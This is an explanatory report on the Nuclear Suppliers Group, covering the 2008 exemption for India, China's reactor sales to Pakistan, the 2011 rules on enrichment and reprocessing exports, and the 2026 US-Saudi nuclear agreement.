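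The lack of figures also hides uneven reporting. A member that sends few denial notifications may have had few suspicious orders, or may be lax about refusing them or telling the others. Officials who quietly persuade a company not to apply for a licence have no formal refusal to report. Members also discuss denials, smuggling attempts and enforcement cases at an annual Information Exchange Meeting, and licensing and enforcement officials meet separately. This may fill some of the gaps, but a warning at an annual meeting could come months after the customer has found another seller.

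Enforcement varies as well. The UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology trigger list requirements* reports that the assurances a buyer's government must give before a trigger-list sale sometimes take weeks, and in a small fraction of cases more than a year, because the guidelines set no deadline and governments with little nuclear industry often need longer to understand the request. Members defend national control on the legal ground that Article III.2 of the NPT places the duty on "each State Party", so each government must answer for its own exports. A practical defence is that the common lists save smaller countries from tracking nuclear technology by themselves. By 2015, 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists, many more than belong to the group. However, adopting a list takes little effort compared with training officials to recognise a suspicious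 order, and the count does not measure how many countries have done that training.

Relations among the members have worsened since 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another member. Several times since then, the members have been unable to agree on the public statement that normally follows the plenary, even though Maletta and colleagues describe its content as largely repetitive. Some chairs have instead posted information on their own page of the group's website.

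In the group's defence, members still agreed on changes to the lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each change needed the consent of Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States. But adjusting the temperature range for a turboexpander does little harm to any member's interests. Sending a denial notification requires more trust, because the government reveals to rival members which customer it suspects, and perhaps hints at how it found out. There are no public figures on whether members have sent fewer notifications since 2022.

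## Why was India exempted in 2008, and what followed?

On 6 September 2008 the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that they could sell India reactors and fuel. India had nuclear weapons, had never joined the NPT and intended to keep part of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors. The group's 1992 rule had barred most nuclear sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards. India fell under that rule because the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and India first tested one in 1974. It could join the treaty only by giving up its bombs, which it refused to do.

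### The bargain of July 2005

In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that the United States would work to lift American and international restrictions on nuclear trade with India. The motive was largely strategic. Washington saw a growing democratic India as a counterweight to China (Hibbs 2024, *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*).

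In return, India would separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol for them. It would also bring its export controls into line with the group's, refrain from passing enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, and continue the halt to testing it had declared after its May 1998 tests.

India decided for itself which plants were civil. In March 2006 Singh offered to put 14 power reactors under safeguards, leaving out eight others and two fast breeder reactors, which make more weapons-usable material than they consume. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards from earlier deals, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*, so the offer added eight reactors to those already covered.

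The duration of the inspections was also in dispute. The preamble to India's safeguards agreement mentioned "corrective actions" that India might take if foreign fuel stopped arriving, and Indian officials spoke of permanent safeguards in return for permanent supplies. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the safeguards were of indefinite duration and could end only under the agreement's terms. India and the agency never published an agreed interpretation. Singh's communist allies opposed the deal because they disliked closer ties with Washington, and he survived a confidence vote over it in July 2008 by 275 to 256. The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement on 1 August.

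### Two meetings in Vienna

The United States sent the suppliers a draft on 6 August that set no conditions, as India had asked. The suppliers discussed it in Vienna on 21 and 22 August, and New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, counted around 50 proposed amendments (Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008)). Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland raised the most serious objections, and Canada and Japan reportedly supported some changes.

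The objectors wanted a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales and an end to trade if India tested again. Other proposals would have required an Additional Protocol and regular reviews of India's conduct. Some American legislators agreed with the objectors. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, warned that an unconditional exemption would contradict US law and put American companies at a disadvantage, since foreign competitors would face fewer restrictions.

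The second meeting began on 4 September. *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan, 2008) reconstructs it from interviews with diplomats in Vienna. Small committees drafted wording, and the Americans passed it to Indian officials, who accepted, changed or rejected it. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated his country's commitments, including the halt to testing. One European diplomat said the turning point came when that statement was circulated, although Ireland and others did not accept it as a substitute for binding conditions.

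India approved a final draft shortly before 11:30 that night, but Austria, Ireland and New Zealand still objected. China's delegates raised no specific objection but said they needed clearance from Beijing. A senior Indian official told Varadarajan that the four countries would be a problem as long as they stayed together, but that none of them "wanted to be the last man standing". American and Indian officials therefore lobbied each government separately overnight. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, telephoned foreign officials, and Bush reportedly spoke to China's president, Hu Jintao.

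According to the Indian official, China gave way first and New Zealand last. According to Pacific Forum (2019), New Zealand accepted the revised text earlier, and Austria and Ireland held out last, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. Both accounts rely on people with an interest in how the events were portrayed. They agree that a few small states delayed the decision for a day and that none was willing to block it alone. One European diplomat said his government and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels". Another said the decision met with "complete silence", according to a Reuters report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

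### What the text says and leaves out

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's decision, which the IAEA published as *INFCIRC/734* (2008), lifts the full-scope safeguards condition for India alone. Members may sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for peaceful use in civil plants under IAEA safeguards. The other guidelines still apply. Members should tell one another at each plenary which trigger-list sales to India they have approved.

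Nuclear testing appears once in the exemption, in a list of Indian steps that members "have taken note" of. The policy is "based on" those commitments, but no clause ends trade if India breaks them. If a member thinks circumstances call for consultation, the group will meet and follow its usual procedure. Under the consensus rule, any one supplier can prevent a collective cut-off.

New Zealand nevertheless declared that it expected the exemption to become "null and void" after an Indian test, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear policy, pointed out that Indian officials thought they had secured the means to withstand the consequences of another test, but the other governments thought they could still isolate India. American law is stricter than the group's text because it requires a cut-off after a test unless the president intervenes.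 The Carnegie Endowment noted that American companies might therefore have to stop selling while their competitors continued.

The exemption leaves enrichment and reprocessing sales to India subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines, under which suppliers in 2008 were asked only to exercise restraint. Many governments had wanted an outright ban on these sales. Argentina and Brazil, which were resisting tighter enrichment rules for everyone, got a phrase added to protect their own positions.

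The objectors settled for less because other members assured them that no supplier currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. The group was also negotiating criteria for all such sales, and one draft criterion would require the buyer to belong to the NPT. American diplomats pointed to that possible rule to talk other governments out of demanding a ban aimed at India. Rice then promised Berman that getting it adopted would be her government's "highest priority", in return for a quick vote in Congress. Both houses approved the US-Indian agreement by large majorities, and it took effect on 6 December 2008 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, 2009).

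### What India and the suppliers gained

Supporters argued that the exemption would open more Indian plants to inspection, tie India to the group's export rules, provide cleaner electricity and strengthen relations with a rising power. Rice called it a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". Opponents said that India was getting the main commercial benefit of the NPT without its main obligation, and that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for bombs. Several of these claims can now be checked. The warhead figures below are estimates that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compiles from public evidence, because the governments concerned do not publish their own.

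| | Around 2008 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Indian power reactors under safeguards | 6 | at least 16 (2026) |
| India's nuclear generating capacity | 4 gigawatts | 8.8 gigawatts (2026) |
| Indian warheads | 60 to 70 | about 180 (2025) |
| Pakistani warheads | about 60 | about 170 (2025) |

The supporters were right that the exemption would bring more reactors under inspection. By April 2026 India was importing fuel for 16 reactors, which the exemption permits only for plants under safeguards. That makes 16 reactors under safeguards, ten more than before the deal and two more than Singh offered in 2006. Inspectors can establish only that material in the civil plants has stayed there, because India keeps a separate weapons sector where they have no access.

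Imported fuel also helped India's reactors run much closer to full power. Nuclear output more than tripled between 2007–08 and 2024–25, while capacity only about doubled. Even Canada, which had cut India off after 1974, resumed sales. In 2015 the Canadian company Cameco contracted to deliver about 7 million pounds of uranium concentrate over five years.

The promised boom in reactor building did not happen. India had hoped to have 20 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020. Hibbs counts 12 planned plants involving American and French industry, none of which had materialised by 2024. The United States, which did most to win the exemption, has so far sold India no reactors under it. Officials from the supplier countries mainly blamed India's liability law, which exposed equipment makers to claims after an accident. India replaced that law in 2025, and in August 2026 its government was planning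 to open the industry to private and foreign investors (The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026)).

India's record on its other promises is fairly good. It has not tested a nuclear device since 1998, and between 2016 and 2018 it joined the other three main export-control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological goods. But an official from one supplier government told Hibbs that India "has been difficult" in these groups, though the official could not give details because of confidentiality rules.

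### Did the imports free uranium for bombs?

India mines little uranium, and before 2008 any that it used in power reactors was unavailable to the reactors that make plutonium for weapons. Once foreign suppliers fuelled the civil reactors, India could use all its own uranium in the plants it had kept closed to inspectors. Members of Congress who opposed the deal expected this to speed up Indian bomb-making and push Pakistan to respond.

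India's stockpile has grown by roughly seven warheads a year since then, which is consistent with the critics' prediction but does not show that imports caused the growth. Ashley Tellis, who advised the American negotiators, had calculated that even on the lowest estimate of India's uranium reserves, its eight uninspected reactors could produce plutonium for more than 2,000 weapons. India has built far fewer, so its reserves were not what limited its arsenal. The more immediate problem before 2008 was how fast India could mine the uranium. Without imports, a shortage of mined uranium might have forced the government to choose between electricity and weapons.

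Pakistan's arsenal grew at about the same pace without an exemption. Some of that growth may be a reaction to the Indian deal, but Pakistan was already expanding its production of weapons material before 2005. It seems that the exemption removed a possible constraint on India's arsenal, and that India has not used most of the freedom this gave it.

An Indian delegate told the UN General Assembly in October 2026 that the fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam had achieved criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself (Free Press Journal's *India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation With Global South As 'Vishwa Bandhu'* (2026)). The 2006 plan leaves the reactor outside safeguards, and India could use the plutonium from it for fuel or weapons.

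### China's reactors at Chashma

Pakistan wanted the same exemption as India but did not get it. Its case was weaker, since the world had learned of A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology only a few years earlier. China still supplied Pakistan with reactors.

Before the 1992 rule, China had contracted to build a power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, where France had once agreed to build a reprocessing plant. The reactor began operating in 2000. When China joined the group in 2004, it told the other members that it would build a second reactor there under the earlier agreement. The United States understood that the second would be the last. In 2010, however, China confirmed that it would build a third and a fourth, which started up in 2016 and 2017. Work on a fifth, more than three times as large, began at the end of 2024.

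All these reactors are under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan's weapons plants are not, so the sales need an exception. According to Hibbs, China claims that it concluded the supply agreements for all the reactors before 1992, and it has kept selling them despite objections from many members. Russia used the same argument for Kudankulam, but it could point to a known agreement. A pre-1992 agreement would have to be extraordinarily open-ended to cover a reactor begun in 2024.

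The Indian exemption made it harder to object to China's reactor sales to Pakistan, though the trade had begun earlier and China might have sold the later reactors anyway. The United States had just spent three years persuading the group to set the rule aside for its partner India, so it was badly placed to insist that China follow the rule with Pakistan. China relied on its own reading of an old contract instead of seeking every member's consent, as the United States had, and so avoided a vote it could have lost. It also got no new commitments from Pakistan, whereas the United States had accepted a published list of commitments from India.

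Members have kept to the restraint on enrichment and reprocessing more closely than to the rule on safeguards. No member is known to have sold either country an enrichment or reprocessing plant since 2008.

### India's anger and its membership bid

In 2011 the group, in which India had no vote, adopted the criterion that enrichment and reprocessing technology should go only to NPT members. Indian officials were angry, because they had described the 2008 decision at home as a "clean" exemption that opened the way to full cooperation. Their case was weak, because the 2008 decision made sensitive sales subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines, so when the group tightened those paragraphs, the limits on India tightened too.

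India and Pakistan both applied for membership in the same month of 2016. At a plenary in Seoul that June, the members decided only to continue discussing how states outside the NPT might take part (World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016)). China's chief negotiator, Wang Qun, said that signing the treaty was one of five criteria the group had set (Business Standard's *China doesn't budge, no NSG for India*). He overstated the requirement, because the group's 2001 guidance says members should consider a candidate's standing under the NPT as one factor, and France was outside the treaty when it helped found the group.

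China wants common membership criteria for all states outside the NPT, which would open the way to Pakistan. India wants the group to judge it on its own record. Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group who now heads the IAEA, drafted terms that could apply to every future candidate. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the terms favoured India. Admitting India or Pakistan first is also a practical worry, because the new member could then veto its rival. The group could make the newcomer promise not to, but that would weaken the consensus rule.

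By some accounts, China alone stopped India from joining in 2016, but Hibbs reported in 2024 that a significant number of members did not want to admit India or Pakistan yet, including some that publicly supported India in principle. As long as China objects, those governments can support India in public without the risk that it will be admitted.

Membership would give India status and a say over the group's rules, including the power to block further tightening like that of 2011. It would add little trade, since the 2008 exemption already lets India buy what it needs and the group could withdraw the exemption only by consensus.

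India's bid for membership has hardly moved since 2016. The plenaries of 2022 and 2023 ended without a decision (Batool 2023, *Player or pawn?*), and in January 2026 the Indian think tank CAPSS still listed China and some European states as opponents (CAPSS 2026). In May, the Argentine ambassador Francisco Tropepi reported on the group's recent work to the NPT review conference without mentioning any membership applications (Tropepi 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). A month later Slovakia, a member of the group, offered the visiting Indian prime minister a "constructive approach" to India's membership (The Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*).

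## What did the 2011 rules on enrichment and reprocessing change?

In June 2011, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, the group's 46 members agreed on a rewrite of paragraphs 6 and 7, which deal with enrichment and reprocessing. The rule that angered India was one line in that rewrite. The table compares the previous version, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007), with the new one, in its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011).

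| | Before June 2011 | Since June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling either technology | Suppliers "should exercise restraint" | Suppliers "should not authorise" a sale unless the buyer meets six criteria |
| Inspections in the buyer's country | Full-scope safeguards, as for any trigger-list item | Full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol, or for the time being a regional arrangement |
| Enriching above 20% | Only with the supplier's consent | Suppliers seek a binding promise not to do it at all |
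| Enrichment know-how | No specific limit | Black-box transfer for proven methods |
| Other members | The supplier consults them if it sees fit | The supplier should consult them on the terms before transfers begin |
| Multinational plants | Suppliers encourage them | No change |

Piet de Klerk, the Dutch diplomat who became the group's chair that month, explained the reasons in an Arms Control Today interview, *The NSG in a Time of Change*. He said suppliers were uneasy because nobody had clearly defined "restraint" and many of them treated it as a ban. The new rules were therefore stricter on paper than the old wording, but they also set out how a country without a plant could qualify for one.

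Limiting enrichment and reprocessing sales to NPT members also closed a gap in the inspection of copied plants. The 1978 guidelines had required inspection of any copy of an imported plant, but the group dropped that clause when it made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, since inspectors would then see any copy anyway. McGoldrick pointed out that the 2008 exemption for India reopened the gap, because India, which is not an NPT member, could in principle import a plant under safeguards and build a copy outside them.

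### From a ban to a list of conditions

Viski (2012), in *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, traces the idea behind the 2011 rules to 2001. Russia's fuel sale to Tarapur had made American officials worry that a supplier might use an exception to sell something more sensitive than fuel. The exposure of the Khan network made the matter urgent. On 11 February 2004, President Bush proposed that members refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country not already running its own full-scale plants. In return, states that renounced both technologies would have reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price.

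Bush's proposal would have barred any country without a working enrichment or reprocessing plant from buying one, even if it had a perfect inspection record. Most members rejected this. France suggested conditions that any state could in principle meet, and Canada soon offered a draft that the group worked from for several years. The United States insisted on the ban until the spring of 2008.

When the Bush administration accepted the list of conditions, it asked for three additions. Suppliers would sell only "black box" plants, which the buyer could run but not copy. They would consider whether a sale might destabilize the region or lead neighbouring countries to want the same technology. They would also not sell the technology to a country that had already agreed to do without it. This last condition was aimed at North and South Korea, which had made such a pledge jointly in 1992.

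In November 2008 the negotiators produced a draft they called the "clean text" because it had no disputed wording left in brackets. The June 2009 plenary in Budapest ended without agreement, as Arms Control Today's *Accord on New Rules Eludes Nuclear Suppliers* reported, and so did the next one in New Zealand. The G8 countries nevertheless pledged in 2009 to follow the clean text, and in 2010 they extended the pledge for at least another year. Of the countries that McGoldrick lists as commercial sellers of enrichment, only the Netherlands was outside the G8, so most of these sellers had accepted the conditions two years before the whole group did.

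### Who objected to what

| Country | Objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil | Requiring an Additional Protocol | Regional inspections accepted for the time being |
| Canada | The black-box rule; judging whether a buyer needs a plant | Black-box rule limited to proven methods; test of need dropped |
| Netherlands | Judging a buyer's needs or its region | Both tests dropped |
| South Africa | Conditions beyond NPT membership, above all the Protocol | Protocol moved to a separate, looser clause |
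| South Korea | Barring states that had renounced the technologies | Dropped in 2008 |
| Spain, Switzerland | The black-box rule, in case they ever joined Urenco | Partners in a joint enterprise may share know-how |
| Turkey | Judging a buyer's region; the black-box rule | Regional test dropped; black-box rule kept |

Most of these governments had no definite plan to buy a plant but wanted to keep the option open. Canada wanted to be able to import centrifuges and improve them until it could compete on the world market. Turkey feared that suppliers would class it as part of an unstable region, and complained to American diplomats that the group should not "victimize" a country for having "problematic" neighbours. South Africa argued that the Additional Protocol was voluntary and that the group should not make it compulsory for buyers. McGoldrick found this argument surprising from a member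 of a group that suppliers had founded because they thought the NPT's own requirements were too weak. Earlier in the talks, South Africa had also been willing to accept a French draft that included the Protocol.

The published accounts differ on two points. Viski writes that the Canadian draft included a test of whether a buyer had an acceptable reason for wanting a plant, while McGoldrick reports that Canada opposed that test when France proposed it. Canada may have changed its mind. Viski also places the clause aimed at the Koreas in the clean text, but the draft of 20 November 2008, which McGoldrick reprints, does not contain it.

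Turkey dropped its objections early in 2011. According to *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011), South Africa was the only member still withholding consent when the Noordwijk meeting opened, and it agreed during the week.

### The six criteria in paragraph 6

Paragraph 6 still begins with a "policy of restraint", especially towards countries whose firms are under active denials from more than one member. Hibbs reports that a denial stays active for two years under the group's practice. Suppliers should then refuse any buyer that does not meet all six of these criteria:

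1. It belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.
2. It has no serious safeguards problem outstanding at the IAEA.
3. It follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls, as Resolution 1540 requires.
4. It has signed an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, guarantees safeguards "in perpetuity" and covers resale.
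5. It has promised the supplier to protect the plant and material to an agreed standard.
6. It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and keeps to the accepted safety conventions.

A country fails the second criterion if the IAEA's staff have reported it for a breach that the agency's board is still considering, if the board has called on it to do more to comply or to build confidence, or if the staff have reported that they cannot carry out safeguards there. Only "serious breaches of proliferation concern" count as breaches, and a country meets the criterion again once the board or the Security Council decides that there are adequate assurances about its programme. The clean text was stricter, because under it any staff report of a serious breach would have counted, including one in the agency's routine annual review.

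The third criterion could exclude many more countries than it seems to if "adhering" to the guidelines requires a formal declaration. Only six states outside the group have made one, and three of them are not in the NPT, so they fail the first criterion. The other three are Jordan, Namibia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirates promised the United States in 2009 not to enrich or reprocess at all. However, paragraph 6 does not define adherence, so a government could argue that following the guidelines in practice is enough.

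The permanent safeguards in the fourth criterion partly address the problem of withdrawal from the NPT. A state that left the treaty would still be obliged to its supplier to allow inspections at the plant. A government prepared to leave the NPT might break that commitment too, but it could then no longer claim to have kept all its commitments.

The last three criteria are easier to meet than the first three, which depend more on the buyer's record, because a willing buyer can satisfy them largely by signing agreements.

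### The Additional Protocol and the regional alternative

The clean text had made the Additional Protocol one of the criteria. The final version puts it in a separate clause, 6(c), under which suppliers should authorise a sale only if the buyer has full-scope safeguards and a Protocol in force. "Pending this", the buyer may instead be implementing "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA, "including a regional accounting and control arrangement" approved by the agency's board.

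The drafters had in mind ABACC, the inspectorate that Argentina and Brazil set up in 1991. Neither country had an Additional Protocol. Brazil objected to the cost and regarded the Protocol as unfair to states without nuclear weapons, and its defence ministry opposed it. Hibbs thought Argentina could have signed without much difficulty but was holding back out of consideration for Brazil.

The clean text had described such an arrangement as achieving "the same objective" as a Protocol. Some members and IAEA officials disputed this, with good reason. ABACC has far weaker powers to look for undeclared activities than a Protocol gives the IAEA. The final version no longer treats the two as equivalent.

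However, the members disagreed about what the clause meant. Four days after the Noordwijk meeting, ABACC announced that the group had recognised its inspection agreement as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol". De Klerk said the clause allowed this alternative "only for a limited period of time", and only for the one existing arrangement. De Klerk's reading fits the word "pending" better, but the clause has no deadline, so a state could rely on it indefinitely. The word "including" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a buyer without a Protocol must have a regional arrangement, or that a regional arrangement is just one example of what would qualify. The difference matters for a buyer with neither, such as Saudi Arabia.

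Under the last two clauses of paragraph 6, the supplier should consult the other members about the non-proliferation terms before transfers begin, though they cannot veto the sale, and should encourage the buyer to accept a jointly run plant instead of a national one. The clause on jointly run plants is almost word for word what suppliers agreed to in 1978.

### What paragraph 7 limits

Paragraph 7 applies only to enrichment and begins with the ceiling of 20% uranium-235. Suppliers should now seek a legally binding promise from the recipient not to enrich above that level, and the old exception for supplier consent is gone. They should also try to design the plant to prevent higher enrichment "to the greatest extent practicable". However, suppliers are only obliged to "seek" the promise, and enriching uranium to 20% already takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

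The black-box rule covers any method shown by 31 December 2008 to enrich uranium "on a significant scale". Suppliers should, as far as practicable, avoid transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology", and should seek the buyer's agreement to conditions that prevent it from copying the plant. They may still share what the buyer's regulators need and what the operators need to install and run the plant safely. The clean text had named the methods covered, including centrifuges and lasers. The final version replaced those names with the test of scale and a looser provision for methods that had not yet met it.

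In practice, the supplier makes the centrifuges and delivers a working plant. In the strictest version, which the United States wanted, the supplier would also help run the plant. The buyer gets enriched uranium but does not learn how to make the machines. McGoldrick lists several sales on such terms. Russia supplied centrifuges to China, and Urenco built a plant in the United States. The French company Areva bought half of the firm that makes Urenco's centrifuges and was using the machines in a French plant without access to the classified designs.

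These cases provide little evidence of how a black box would work in a country new to enrichment. China, France and the United States could all enrich uranium already, and all had nuclear weapons, so none of them needed to copy the supplier's technology to get a bomb. McGoldrick also doubted that the American arrangements would suit every country, since they relied on review by the US regulator and on Urenco employees with American citizenship who could see the designs. Even a perfect black box only prevents copying, so a government could still expel the supplier's staff and try to use the plant to make material for weapons.

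Paragraph 7 has no equivalent for reprocessing. Reprocessing technology is harder to keep secret because the United States declassified it many years ago.

Partners in a "cooperative enrichment enterprise" may share enabling technology, the know-how that other buyers should not receive, if they agree to do so under their usual procedures. Even a joint project between two companies from different countries qualifies. A country could therefore acquire centrifuge know-how by becoming a partner instead of a customer, though it would need the existing partners' consent and the criteria in paragraph 6 would still apply. The clean text did not contain this exemption, which suits existing partnerships such as Urenco and also meets the Spanish and Swiss concern.

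Under the remaining clauses, the supplier and buyer should consult the IAEA before construction of the plant starts, so that the design makes inspection easier. The supplier should also satisfy itself that the buyer's security is at least as good as its own.

### Eligible, but with no right to receive

Paragraph 7 opens by stating that "All States that meet the criteria in paragraph 6 above are eligible" for enrichment transfers, a sentence that was not in the clean text. The paragraph also requires its special arrangements to be consistent with Article IV of the NPT and bars suppliers from using them to "abrogate the rights" of states that qualify. A buyer could cite these lines to argue that a supplier owes it a plant, or even the know-how.

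The argument fails because the guidelines allow suppliers to sell to an eligible state, but no clause obliges them to. A buyer must meet "at least" the six criteria, and paragraph 4(e) lets suppliers add their own conditions as a matter of national policy. Under paragraph 10, whatever the other paragraphs allow, suppliers should approve a trigger-list export only if they are satisfied that it will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

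Clause 6(b) gives suppliers still more freedom, and it came out of the longest dispute in the negotiation. Under the clean text, suppliers "should consider" general conditions of stability, whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for the plant, and whether the sale would harm the buyer's stability and security. Critics called these criteria subjective. Canada, the Netherlands, South Africa and Turkey held that a country that kept its promises should not lose access because of someone's opinion of its energy plans or its neighbours. In the final version, suppliers should consult the buyer to make sure the plant is for peaceful purposes, and may take into account "at their national discretion, any relevant factors as may be applicable".

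Hibbs concluded that the change would "have no effect in substance", since a supplier could still refuse for any of the old reasons. That is true of refusals, but the objectors' change also made sales easier to approve. Under the clean text, a government that wanted to sell a plant in a tense region was supposed to consider the danger, and other members could have asked it to explain its conclusion. Now it can decide that regional stability is not a relevant factor.

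### Two imagined applicants

Suppose two NPT members with full-scope safeguards, Ruritania and Freedonia, each ask a supplier for a centrifuge plant.

Ruritania has six power reactors and an Additional Protocol, and has declared that it follows the group's guidelines. A neighbouring country has announced that it will match any enrichment plant Ruritania builds.

Freedonia has one reactor. It has no Additional Protocol and no regional inspectorate. It has reported on its export controls to the Security Council but has never declared that it follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Inspectors found uranium particles at a site Freedonia had not declared, and the IAEA's board has called on the country to explain them. In the past year, two members of the group have refused to sell dual-use machines to Freedonian companies.

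| Test | Ruritania | Freedonia |
|---|---|---|
| In the NPT and complying | Passes | A member, but the supplier must judge its compliance |
| No serious safeguards problem | Passes | Fails until the board is satisfied |
| Follows the guidelines and has reported on export controls | Passes | Has reported, but probably fails without a declaration |
| Agreement with the supplier | Passes once it signs | Could pass by signing |
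| Physical protection and safety | Passes | Could pass by making and keeping the commitments |
| Additional Protocol or alternative | Passes | Fails, unless the supplier finds another agreement "appropriate" |
| Refusals by more than one member | None | Reason for extra restraint, but not an automatic bar |
| Need for the plant and effect on the region | National discretion | Does not arise, since it has already failed |

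Ruritania is eligible, but under the guidelines one supplier could refuse to sell because of the neighbour's threat and another could sell despite it. A government that sells should consult the other members on the terms, seek the 20% undertaking and deliver the plant as a black box.

Suppliers should turn Freedonia down for now, but it could qualify later by satisfying the board, bringing a Protocol into force and declaring adherence. If a member sold Freedonia a plant before then, the others could object, as they did when Russia supplied Tarapur, but the guidelines contain no penalty.

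### Reception and later versions

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* presented the rules together with the IAEA's December 2010 decision to set up a nuclear fuel bank. The combination resembled Bush's original offer of fuel in exchange for restraint, but without the demand that countries renounce the technologies. The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Suppliers Rules a Net Plus* called the guidelines clearer and tougher.

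De Klerk expected little immediate effect, because sales of either technology were already rare. He hoped the rules would encourage prospective buyers to adopt the Additional Protocol. Hibbs thought the rules would be most useful to countries that develop the technologies in future and have to decide what restraint means for their own exports. Members remained free to interpret the rules for themselves. In October 2011 the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said the rules would not prevent France from selling enrichment or reprocessing technology to India, which fails the first criterion.

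The members also promised to review the arrangements for enrichment exports every five years from 2013. The IAEA published the 2016 version of the guidelines after the first review was due, but paragraphs 6 and 7 changed only in renumbered references and minor wording. Under a new paragraph 12, suppliers should make it easier for countries to obtain nuclear material for peaceful uses and encourage them to buy fuel services on the international market. This supports the policy of withholding, since a country that can rely on buying fuel has less reason to want its own plant.

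The changes the Nuclear Suppliers Group reported from its 2023 plenary were technical updates to the control lists. The version of the group's official history that the IAEA circulated in May 2026 records no later amendment to either paragraph. That is weak evidence that none was made, because the history's chronology also omits the 2011 rewrite and the five-yearly reviews.

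## Does the US-Saudi agreement of 2026 break the 2011 rules?

In July 2026 the United States, which had led the campaign for the 2011 rules, signed a nuclear agreement that could lead to an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. Signing it did not break the rules, because they cover transfers and the United States has not transferred anything. But Saudi Arabia would not qualify for a plant today, so delivering one on the present terms would break the rules.

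### The path to enrichment

American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country without a "123 agreement", named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. The United States and Saudi Arabia had discussed one for more than ten years, but the talks kept stalling because Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment and reprocessing or adopt an Additional Protocol. President Donald Trump's administration dropped both demands. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed the agreement on 20 July, and the Saudi energy minister signed it two days later.

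The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, reviewed its terms in detail. Once the agreement takes effect, the two governments will begin a two-year study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. Nobody may enrich uranium under the agreement until both governments have finished the study and agreed in writing to proceed. A plant using American technology could then enrich to 5%. After a second study, the limit could rise to 20%, the ceiling in the 2011 rules.

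Two side letters remain secret. According to press reports that the association cites, the United States might build and run a "black box" plant that Saudi Arabia could not copy. If the study rejected an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia would reportedly be free after ten years to develop its own or find another supplier.

The agreement's public text is more cautious than the headlines suggested. It does not oblige the United States to supply sensitive technology (Menton, 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). Trump announced that there would be "no enrichment of material!" But the agreement he sent to Congress provides for enrichment, so he can keep that promise only by withholding consent later.

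### Inspections at covered sites

Saudi Arabia is a party to the NPT, and in 2024, after repeated requests from the IAEA, it agreed to ordinary full-scope safeguards. The United States negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, to be carried out by the IAEA, instead of an Additional Protocol. The agency's board must approve the agreement before any nuclear cooperation begins.

The extra inspections apply only at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Inspectors could visit these sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there, and take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia would have to describe every building on these sites and give the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work.

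Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, called these "added layers of very stringent verification". That fairly describes the covered sites, but a government that wanted a secret centrifuge plant would build it elsewhere. The Arms Control Association found no right for inspectors to demand access to undeclared locations, and such access is the main reason for having an Additional Protocol. If a visit to a covered site left a question open, the two governments would only have to consult the agency about how to resolve it. The arrangement also wouldn't cover uranium mining and milling that Saudi Arabia did alone.

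### Congress and the Abraham Accords

Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, which he could veto. House Democrats had introduced one by 17 September (Zengerle 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*), and Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October.

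On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote within days. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported that their resolution was unlikely to pass because Republicans control both chambers until January. The agreement was not yet in force at the start of December, but AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states, expected it to be by the end of the month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

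The new Democratic majorities could still attach conditions. Congress did this to an earlier nuclear agreement with China by making export licences depend on certification that China was meeting certain non-proliferation terms.

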